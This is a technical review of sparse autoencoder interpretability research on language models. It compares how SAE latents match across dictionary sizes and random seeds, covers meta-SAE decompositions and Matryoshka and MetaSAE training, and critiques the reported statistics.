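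Without the retraining, the error began to rise as latents from more sizes were added, because latents with cosines just under 0.7 still overlap and count the same thing several times. How "novel" a latent is is therefore a matter of degree.

Sorting by decoder direction also ignores when latents fire. For their two smallest SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity among pairs with a cosine above 0.5. That is reassuring for these SAEs, but the two measures aren't guaranteed to agree. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two SAEs can both reconstruct perfectly while a pair of latents points in exactly the same direction and never fires together. The reverse is also possible, with perpendicular latents that always fire together.

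Splitting produces a milder version of the problem. In an idealised model, several narrow latents replace a broad one. They all share its direction, but each fires on only part of its inputs. If the inputs are divided equally among four narrow latents, each has a decoder cosine of 1 with the broad latent but an activation similarity of only 0.5. Suvorikova and colleagues divide the broad latent's weight among the narrow ones according to how much of its activity each takes over, rather than swapping whole groups.

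### Latents with more than one parent

Some connected groups contain one latent from the smaller SAE and one or more from the larger, as every group would if larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones. In the discussion below their post, Bussmann and Leask mention a weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE that becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the 49,152-latent SAE. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the new latents' directions.

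Even between the two smallest SAEs, 879 of the larger one's latents have a close match in the smaller one, which has only 768 latents. At least 111 of those 879 must therefore share their nearest neighbour with another latent.

Some latents in the larger SAE are close to several latents in the smaller one, which splitting alone does not predict. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The nine latents carry no extra information about colours or shapes, but the training objective rewards them because they give a sparser description. This can happen even if colour and shape are independent.

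If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to connect it to both. Each colour and each shape connects to three combinations, so all fifteen latents form one group. You can't replace "blue" with its three combinations without also swapping the rest of the group.

A combination of three equal parts would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them, so the threshold would class it as novel although it contains nothing new. The insertion test partly guards against this misclassification, because the smaller SAE already reconstructs all three parts and adding the combination would raise the error. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, so few of them can be pure combinations. Meta-autoencoders, which break latents down directly, test for composition without relying on this threshold.

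### Latents that recur at every larger size

Stitching starts from the larger dictionary and compares its latents with those of the smaller one. You can also start from the smaller dictionary and count how many of its latents remain in every larger one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses this approach to defend the idea that networks have a definite list of features, which it calls atoms.

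If every representation is a sum of at most K atoms from a fixed list of M, the atoms' directions are distinct enough to identify which ones are present, and the inputs include a rich enough variety of atom combinations, then the list is provably the only efficient dictionary, in essence. No other dictionary that reproduces the representations exactly can use fewer than K latents per input, and any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K for some inputs.

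Real SAEs are much too small to hold every atom, so the more useful result is about undersized dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is present, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all atoms that are rarer than the m most common. A dictionary with m latents, the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible error recovers atom i whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant C. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a small vocabulary for daily life. If you see a tree by a sidewalk every morning, you could save space with a single word for the pair. But then you would need a clumsy phrase to describe a tree on its own, so it's usually better to keep the ordinary words.

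The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only like √m, so they make up a shrinking share of the dictionary. The theorem also doesn't give a value for C, so it doesn't predict what percentage of latents should recur. It does predict that common latents should recur in larger dictionaries, whereas pure splitting would replace them all with narrower ones.

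To test this, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They matched each dictionary one-to-one with every larger one, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. A latent is persistent if it has a partner in all of them. They also retrained three of the SAEs on Google's Gemini embeddings with another seed:

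| Latents | Larger dictionaries | Persistent | Persistent, other seed | Matched between the two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 57.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 72.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 48.8% | 54.5% |

The persistence rates hardly change with the seed, so they are not due to chance in one training run. The rates for the second embedding model, Nemotron, were somewhat lower, at 50.6%, 69.4% and 38.9%. The test is stricter for some rows than for others, because a latent in the smallest dictionary must have a match in eight other dictionaries, while one in the dictionary of 32,768 must have a match in only two.

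The last column is the most informative. At 512 latents, retraining at the same size preserves nearly the whole dictionary, but about 41% of it has no match in at least one larger SAE, so size accounts for most of that loss. At 32,768 latents, almost half of the dictionary has no match even when the size stays the same, and moving to two larger sizes lowers the match rate by only six more points. Much of what looks like an effect of size in large dictionaries may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

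### Is there a core that doesn't depend on size?

The number of persistent latents grows from 303 to 2,974 and then 15,881, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent has an 80% to 92% chance of firing more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. Larger SAEs had about as many common latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. By contrast, when Peng and colleagues grouped the same data with k-means, a standard clustering method, all the clusters became smaller as their number grew.

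SAEs trained on separate collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The collections shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%, of their principal components, the directions of greatest variance, so similar overall statistics can't fully explain the SAEs' overlap.

That is fairly strong evidence for a core of common latents that recur across sizes, but weaker evidence for atoms. Common patterns supply more training examples and contribute more to the error, so any reasonable method should find them more reliably, whether or not the network is built from indivisible parts. Persistence was also higher in Peng and colleagues' simulations, which used artificial data made from known atoms. When the SAEs had the correct sparsity, 94% to 96% of latents were persistent by activation similarity at a threshold of 0.8. In the real dictionaries of 4,096 latents, the figures were 60%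 and 66% by the same measure, even with a looser threshold of 0.7. Real embeddings are messier than simulated ones, but the gap is large enough that many features may not fit the theory.

The matching rule is also loose enough to make "the same latent" ambiguous. Two directions can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and still be at right angles to each other, so a persistent latent's matches in two larger dictionaries may not resemble each other at all.

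A latent can also keep almost the same direction in a larger dictionary but detect far fewer of the same inputs. In the 512-latent Gemini SAE, one latent detects words that start with "a", including 96% of those that start with "ab" and 88% of those that start with "ap". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent points in almost the same direction but detects only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words, because narrower latents have absorbed the others, as described earlier. In the SAE with 131,072 latents, the general latent again detects most of both groups, at 95% and 93%.

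Peng and colleagues expected general latents to return in larger dictionaries. An SAE with room for only one latent learns a blend that covers all pets. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. They call the blends molecules, and argue that larger dictionaries should eventually break them up. In their tests on word prefixes, places and species, both general and specific categories were easiest to detect with a single latent in the dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

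A list of separate latents can also represent a curved feature. Embeddings of the 366 calendar dates form a ring, and the activations of just twelve month-related latents reproduce its shape. This example doesn't test whether the list has to divide the curve at particular points, because each date included the name of its month, which supplied obvious places to divide it.

### Size or sparsity?

Leask and colleagues say that a larger dictionary has room to combine features that a smaller one kept apart, which seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' view that a large enough dictionary separates what a smaller one had blended.

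Much of the difference may come from how many latents could be active at once. The GPT-2 SAEs had a fixed L1 penalty, so the number of active latents stayed near 40 however large the dictionary was. When few latents can be active per token, a "blue square" latent is useful because it takes the place of two, one for "blue" and one for "square". Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 active latents in their smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest, which makes it easier to use separate latents.

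Their control experiment also supports this. When they gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. They conclude that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. But more active latents didn't make dictionaries agree better overall. With 128 active latents, persistence into the larger Gemini dictionaries fell to 43.2%, 58.7% and 39.3%. For Nemotron, it fell at the two smaller sizes and rose slightly at the largest.

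A weak sparsity penalty can also inflate the number of features an SAE appears to find. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested SAEs on small networks trained on a task with a known number of meaningful features. With a moderate L1 penalty, the number of features the SAE found levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a penalty ten times weaker, it kept rising at every size tested because the SAE split single features into spurious pieces. The size of a dictionary alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether its extra latents are new features, combinations of features or fragments of them.

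A larger dictionary is not always more useful. In GPT-2, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserves more of the model's predictive performance as the dictionary grows, from 91.5% with 768 latents to 98.0% with 98,304. But when Leask and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detected a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, the best dictionary size varied by dataset. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how reliably Gemma Scope latents fire on text that matches what they respond to. The average score fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million.

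All the stitching results come from small models, the largest with about two billion parameters, and the detailed results on moving from one dictionary size to the next come from GPT-2 alone. Peng and colleagues used much larger dictionaries, but on embeddings of whole texts. They suggest the residual stream, where Leask and colleagues did their stitching, as a natural next place to test the theory.

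## Can latents be broken into smaller parts?

In the stitching experiments, some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents of a smaller SAE at once. If these latents are combinations, and so not atomic, that could also explain part of the mismatch between dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary has a latent for "blue square" and another has one for "blue circle". If "blue", "square" and "circle" are perpendicular and equally strong, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. This is below the usual threshold of 0.7, so they don't count as a match even though both contain "blue".

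### Why sparsity rewards combinations

In the earlier example of three colours and three shapes, a single "blue square" latent fires in place of separate "blue" and "square" latents. This lowers an L1 SAE's penalty from 2 to about 1.41, as in absorption. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but a combined latent frees one of the k places, which another latent can use to reduce the reconstruction error.

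Representing combinations takes more latents than representing their parts. Thirty colours and thirty shapes need 60 separate latents or 900 combined ones, and each combination is thirty times rarer than its parts. You would therefore expect combined latents mainly in large dictionaries, and for parts that often occur together.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., 2024) tested this on a tiny network that represents four features in two dimensions. The features can be thought of as two colours and two shapes, where each input has one colour and one shape. The network stored the two colours as opposite directions, and the two shapes as opposite directions at right angles to the colours. L1 SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the four diagonal directions, one for each combination of colour and shape.

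The diagonals score better on the training objective. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, exact reconstruction has an average L1 penalty of 1 with the single features and 0.94 with the diagonals. If the two strengths are always equal, the average penalties are 1 and 0.71.

Learning combinations is arguably not an error, because the training data don't show which axes the researchers had in mind, and when the strengths are always equal, every activation lies on a diagonal. Anders and colleagues concede that the combinations are probably the more natural description in that case, so they also tried inputs of which 75% contained one feature alone. More SAEs then found the single features, but combinations largely persisted. By the same calculation, the single features now have the lower penalty (about 0.63 against 0.77 with independent strengths),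 so the objective alone doesn't explain the remaining combinations. The SAEs that learned them had probably got stuck in a worse solution.

Penalizing similar decoder directions didn't help, because the diagonals are exactly as far apart as the single features. Anders and colleagues expect the single features to return when each set has many members and every combination is rare. Their toy model has only two members per set, so it shows that composition can happen but not how common it is in a language model.

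### Training an SAE on another SAE's directions

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary with a meta-autoencoder, or meta-SAE. It approximates each decoder direction **d**ᵢ of the original SAE as a sum of its own latents, the meta-latents:

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{c} + \sum_{k} g_{ik}\,\mathbf{m}_k$$

where **m**ₖ is the direction of meta-latent k, **c** is a constant offset, and the weights gᵢₖ are never negative and mostly zero. No text enters the training.

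The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 latents of the GPT-2 dictionary from the stitching experiments, with each latent as one training example. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used the BatchTopK rule with an average of four active per latent, so each meta-latent helps to describe about 85 latents on average. Because the training set was small, training went through it 2,000 times.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. If the directions were random in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain only about 5% of each one. Training the meta-latents could raise that somewhat, but not close to 55%, so the latents of a large dictionary clearly share a lot of structure.

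Many of the decompositions are easy to read:

| Latent | Its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | famous people; science and scientists; German; astronomy and space; words that begin with a capital E; electricity |
| Rugby | Ireland; sports activities; sports leagues; words that begin with R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

To check this beyond a few examples, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explain each latent based on text that activates it. The model then explained each meta-latent by finding what its latents had in common. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, the researchers gave the model the explanations of that latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

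This test is fairly easy. The four wrong options were random latents from the same dictionary, so one relevant meta-latent, such as "sports activities", may be enough to distinguish rugby from unrelated topics. The explanations of the meta-latents also drew on the explanations of the latents they were used to identify. The result is good evidence that the parts are usually on topic, but a decomposition could pass with one sensible part and three irrelevant ones. Wrong options from the same field, such as cricket and football for rugby, would make a better test.

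### Are the parts like the latents of a smaller SAE?

If latents in large SAEs combine what smaller SAEs represent separately, meta-latents should resemble the latents of a smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues found high cosine similarities between their 2,304 meta-latents and the 3,072 latents of an ordinary SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

They then replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar decoder direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the meta-SAE's encoder. The meta-SAE's reconstruction became only slightly worse. So latents from a small SAE can serve as parts of latents from a large one, and the decompositions are not an artifact of how the meta-SAE was trained.

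The parts may not be simpler in any absolute sense. Peng and colleagues, whose theory of atomic features was discussed in the previous section, expect the reverse, because a small dictionary has to blend features that a larger one separates. On their account, a broad latent such as "science and scientists" could be a blend. The replacement test is consistent with both views, because a broad category can help describe many narrower latents whether or not the network treats it as a unit.

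### Shared structure is not always composition

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a later paper on SAE training, cites the large share of variance that meta-SAEs explain as a sign that standard SAEs have many "redundant and composite features". This reading is typical, but the percentage alone can't distinguish redundancy from composition.

Suppose the latents come in clusters, like the separate weekday latents that replace a general one in a larger dictionary, and each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the centre of its cluster. A single meta-latent at each centre would explain about 55% of the variance, even though no latent combines several parts. Neighbouring latents that tile a curve would also compress well, for much the same reason.

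The number of active meta-latents also doesn't show that latents are made of smaller parts. The average of four is a setting, and the BatchTopK rule would impose it even if most latents had only one real part. The evidence for composition therefore comes mainly from decompositions like Einstein's, where several quite different parts all make sense. These results don't show what share of the dictionary's latents decompose this way.

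The meta-SAE also leaves almost 45% of the variance unexplained. Some of it may be parts that the meta-SAE missed, and some may be specific to the latent. "Scientist", "German" and "famous person" describe Max Planck as well as they describe Einstein, so something else has to distinguish the two. The SAE's encoder helps distinguish them by activating the latent on Einstein and not on Planck, but the meta-SAE doesn't use the encoder.

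The amount of variance left unexplained depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every latent and explain all the variance without breaking any of them into parts. With fewer, it has to use directions that many latents share. Meta-latents may also be combinations, since the meta-SAE was trained to favor sparsity too, and one could train a third SAE on their directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents they decomposed are not canonical units, but they don't claim to have found the units that are.

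Some of the parts look superficial. The Californian cities in the Android latent presumably reflect where technology companies have their offices, and "words starting with E" has nothing to do with who Einstein was. But "words starting with E" may still be a real part of the activation, because a decoder direction has to rebuild everything that the network represents when the latent fires, and for the token "Einstein" this can include its first letter. Chanin and colleagues found that the latent for "short" had a small component along the "starts with S" direction, which affected how the model spelled the word.

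### Atomic for what purpose?

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object that researchers ask for properties such as atomicity without first saying what the latents are for. In their framework, a unit is atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it without dividing it further, and the right level of detail depends on which concepts one wants to explain. A dictionary with too few latents for those concepts has to leave some out or mix them, while one with too many has latents that never fire or that duplicate each other.

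On this view, the Einstein latent could be a good unit for explaining how a model recalls facts about famous people and a bad one for explaining how it spells. I find nothing in the meta-SAE results that contradicts this, because they show that a finer description exists but not that the network computes with it.

The 55% figure counts every latent equally, but some latents are much more active than others. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents each, and found that the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents with the largest shares were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A meta-SAE weights these latents the same as ones that fire once in a million tokens, so it could decompose most of a dictionary well and still fail to decompose the latents that matter most in practice.

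### Matryoshka SAEs

If the preference for sparsity causes composition, a different training objective should reduce it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

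Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of nested sizes.

This discourages combinations because all the nested dictionaries use the same latent activations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are among the first latents. If they didn't activate on blue squares, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct those inputs badly. So both have to activate, and a later "blue square" latent would only repeat the same information.

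To measure composition, Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and five nested sizes, along with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same five sizes and similar sparsity. They then trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions, each with a quarter as many meta-latents as there were latents and an average of four active. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance for the ordinary SAE and 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. The share grew with dictionary size for the ordinary SAEs but stayed roughly constant for the Matryoshka SAE. (The match with the earlier 55.47% is a coincidence, since that meta-SAE had only one meta-latent for every 21 latents.)

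A low score is good only if the latents still work well, because a dictionary of random directions would be the hardest of all to compress. Here they mostly do. Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active, explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for ordinary SAEs. Their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49, and they were better at removing one concept without disturbing others. They took about 50% longer to train.

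The results were less impressive on small networks trained to play chess and Othello, where the state of the board provides a list of true features to look for. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features about as well as other designs, or somewhat worse when many latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues give these results less weight because the networks are so small. Still, a lower meta-SAE score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is closer to the true list, and a score of 42% suggests that some shared structure remains.

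### Penalising latents that decompose

A more direct approach is to put the meta-SAE into the training loop. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, gives each latent a penalty that is large when the meta-SAE reconstructs its direction well:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

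Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction, n is the number of latents, λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ² determines how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1 and a direction of length one, the penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0.64 for one that misses 45% of the squared length, and 0.37 for one that misses all of it.

Training alternates between the two SAEs. The main SAE trains for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed, and the penalty pushes each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps to reconstruct the new directions. The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents.

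Levinson measured success in two ways. The first was the average absolute correlation between the firing of two latents, across about 209 million pairs. The best of nine settings lowered it by 7.5% compared with an ordinary SAE. The second was fuzzing, a test in which a language model uses a description of a latent to tell real examples of its firing from altered ones. The average score rose 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

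The penalty raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. A stronger penalty, with λ₂ at 1.0, raised the average correlation by 2.6% to 3.8% instead of lowering it, and raised reconstruction error by 13% to 20%.

The evidence for both gains is weaker than it looks. The ordinary SAE used as the baseline had an average correlation of 0.00227, and the best jointly trained one had about 0.00210. But Levinson also reports four other ordinary SAEs, which all averaged about 0.00215. Compared with those, the best jointly trained SAE is only about 2% better, and the other eight settings are no better at all. Unless those four runs differed in some other way, the baseline was unusually high.

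Only 51.6% of matched latents improved on fuzzing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that choices in the scoring procedure strongly affect automated interpretability scores, including fuzzing. Levinson scored both SAEs with the same procedure, which helps the comparison, but a different procedure might give a larger or smaller gain.

The individual examples are more persuasive. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", and the jointly trained SAE had a separate latent for each sense. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that had not fully converged, separate latents for baking and web browsers likewise replaced a single "cookies" latent. The new latents weren't always easier to describe, however. The original "too" latent had a fuzzing score of 0.73, and its two replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17.

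These examples also differ from Einstein because the "too" latent fires when either of two senses is present, while a latent for a combination, such as "blue square" or Einstein, fires only when all of its parts are. A meta-SAE can't distinguish the two cases, because both kinds of latent can have a decoder direction that is a sum of parts. Separating the senses of "too" is useful, but it doesn't show that joint training breaks up combinations like Einstein. Breaking up Einstein would require latents for "scientist", "German" and "famous person" to fire alongside one for whatever is specific to him. With an average of 64 active latents per token, these would displace others. Levinson acknowledges that a single latent for Einstein may be a good use of the dictionary.

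## How many latents return when only the random seed changes?

When Peng and colleagues retrained a dictionary of 32,768 latents at the same size, almost half of the original latents had no match in the new dictionary. Dictionaries of different sizes can also differ because the larger one has more capacity, so researchers isolate the seed's effect by changing only the seed.

### Nine dictionaries for one layer

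Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens of text, in the same order, for all nine. Under the strict matching rule described earlier, two of these SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was about 30%.

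The cosines of the matched pairs cluster around two values, one high and one low, so many latents come back almost unchanged and many others don't come back at all. This clustering also makes the threshold of 0.7 less arbitrary. According to an earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, they chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree.

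With nine SAEs, you can also ask whether the same latents fail to return each time. About 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each new SAE, the share that missed all eight would be

$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

or just over 1%. So some latents are much more reproducible than others. If 42% is typical of all the pairs, the 65% of latents that returned at least once did so in about two thirds of the comparisons.

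The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added more seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero. This suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs one trained, although nine runs are not many to extrapolate from.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The EleutherAI post describes the same network, layer, dictionary size, amount of data and matching rule, but reports that 53% of latents were shared, not 42%. Neither document explains the difference. In the post's comparison, adding a third SAE lowered the share of unmatched latents from 47% to 35%.

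### What the unmatched latents respond to

An unmatched latent could be a failure of training that responds to nothing in particular. To test this, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text that activates it. The same model then used the explanation to guess which of 200 new passages activate the latent. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the explanations scored above 0.8.

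Latents found in more SAEs had higher explanation scores on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, fires on single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. In another pair, with a similarity of 0.97, both latents fire on adverbs of frequency such as "often", and their explanations scored 0.94 and 0.99.

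The court-citation example is not typical, because Paulo and Belrose picked unmatched pairs with a high score in one SAE and a low score in the other. It may also exaggerate the gap between the dictionaries. The nearest of 32,768 random directions would usually have a cosine of about 0.15, so a partner at 0.10 is probably a leftover from the one-to-one matching. The second SAE may have another latent that is closer to court citations, but still not close enough to count as a match.

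Rarity partly explains the unmatched latents, since a latent that fires rarely gets fewer training examples. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none. But a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than some latents with counterparts in all eight, so matching does not increase steadily with frequency.

EleutherAI suggested that these frequent but unmatched latents were due to splitting or absorption. If several ways of absorbing specific cases give a similar loss, SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different ones. Paulo and Belrose later found no evidence of absorption in these SAEs, but noted that the usual test was designed for the residual stream and may not detect absorption in a feedforward block. The most frequent latents also tended to have the worst explanations, so some may respond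 to patterns that are hard to describe.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated reappearance probabilities from 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token, and every seed was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 91 of the 95 comparisons, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most four. Given the overall average, the remaining 38% must have reappeared roughly 60% to 65% of the time on average. In another set of results for the same layer and dictionary size, 45% of latents were stable and 8% were unstable, so these shares too are uncertain by several percentage points.

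Unstable latents were rarer. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their explanations were also different in kind. Here are some examples:

| Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|
| "Tor" at the start of words | The phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose |
| Words containing "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium" | The phrase "no longer" and similar negations |
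| Words that start with "wa", "por", "po" or similar letters | Words related to peace and calmness |

The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable latents. "Phrase" was more common for stable latents, appearing in 32.0% of their explanations and 4.1% of those of unstable latents. Given 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 others as describing stable or unstable latents with 88% accuracy, from their text alone.

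A latent that responds to a substring can still be stable. Because stable latents are much more common overall, the percentages above correspond to about 740 stable latents with "substring" in their explanation and about 400 unstable ones. Some substring latents do look arbitrary, such as one for words that start with "wa", "por" or "po", and another run could easily group the same word fragments differently.

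### Why the headline percentages differ

A reader could come away from these two studies believing either that most latents are lost when the seed changes or that most are kept. A survey by Barez and colleagues sides with the first reading, and reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds. Much of the contrast comes from comparing numbers that measure different things:

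| | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the SAEs were trained | Output of a feedforward block | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| What counts as a match | Encoder and decoder agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | One decoder cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Average chance of a match in another SAE | 42% | About 75% |
| Latents that never or almost never return | 35% (none of 8) | 10% (at most 4 of 95) |

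The 42% for Pythia should be compared with the 75% for GPT-2. The 52% of GPT-2 latents that count as stable is a much stricter figure, because it excludes even a latent that returns nine times out of ten. The 35% of latents unique to one SAE and the 10% that are unstable are also defined differently. A latent with a 10% chance of returning in each comparison would miss all eight 43% of the time and count as unique, but over 95 comparisons it would usually return too often to count as unstable.

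Even the comparable figures differ widely, probably in part because of the matching rule. The Pythia study also required the encoders to match, which rules out some pairs that would count as matches in the GPT-2 study. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one matching makes almost no difference, as described earlier.

Dictionary size also affects how many latents return, at least at the extremes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 latents to categorize the reasoning steps of the model ORZ-7B. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of the latents matched, or 14 out of 15. With so few latents, each one has to cover a broad pattern that accounts for a lot of the variation in the data, which leaves few other ways to divide it. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as they made the dictionary larger.

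But the effect of dictionary size varies between models and layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share hardly changed at layer 7 of GPT-2 (45% to 43%), rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, and fell from 68% to 51% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

The choice of layer can have a larger effect than this. In GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents, 34% were stable and 22% unstable at layer 4, compared with 48% and 3% at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs on feedforward blocks agreed better than SAEs on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia.

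The two studies are most comparable on Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents. On the residual stream at layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 57% of latents as stable. Since each of these returned at least 95% of the time, the average chance of a match was at least 54%, compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a feedforward block. The model and dictionary size are nearly the same, so the gap must come from the part of the network, the matching rule or the way the SAEs were trained. The next section covers how the number of active latents, the type of SAE and the length of training affect agreement.

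An early version of the Paulo and Belrose paper concluded that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. That figure fairly describes one pair of SAEs under one strict rule, but it can't be assumed to hold for SAEs in general.

### Do unstable latents matter?

If unstable latents do little, a researcher could ignore them and rely on the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking latents, that is, by setting their activations to zero and rebuilding the activation **x** from the rest. For a set M of masked latents, the explained variance is

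$$\text{EV}(M) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(-M)}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(-M)}$ is the reconstruction without those latents and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. They also put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, so a fair test has to remove more of them. The researchers compared masking N stable latents with masking 4N unstable ones, choosing both sets at random and repeating the draw ten times. Going by average firing rates, the unstable set fires about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable set. Masking the unstable latents still lowered explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on next-token loss, while masking the stable ones worsened both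 far more. The result held when the researchers rescaled each reduced reconstruction to its original length, so shorter vectors alone don't explain it.

This is because few unstable latents are active at once. Multiplying the number of latents in each group by their average firing rate gives about 38 stable latents and 3 unstable ones among the 64 active on a typical token. The other 23 or so come from the latents in between, which the test did not alter. The test therefore shows that the least reproducible tenth of the dictionary has little effect, but not that every latent missing from some other SAE can be ignored.

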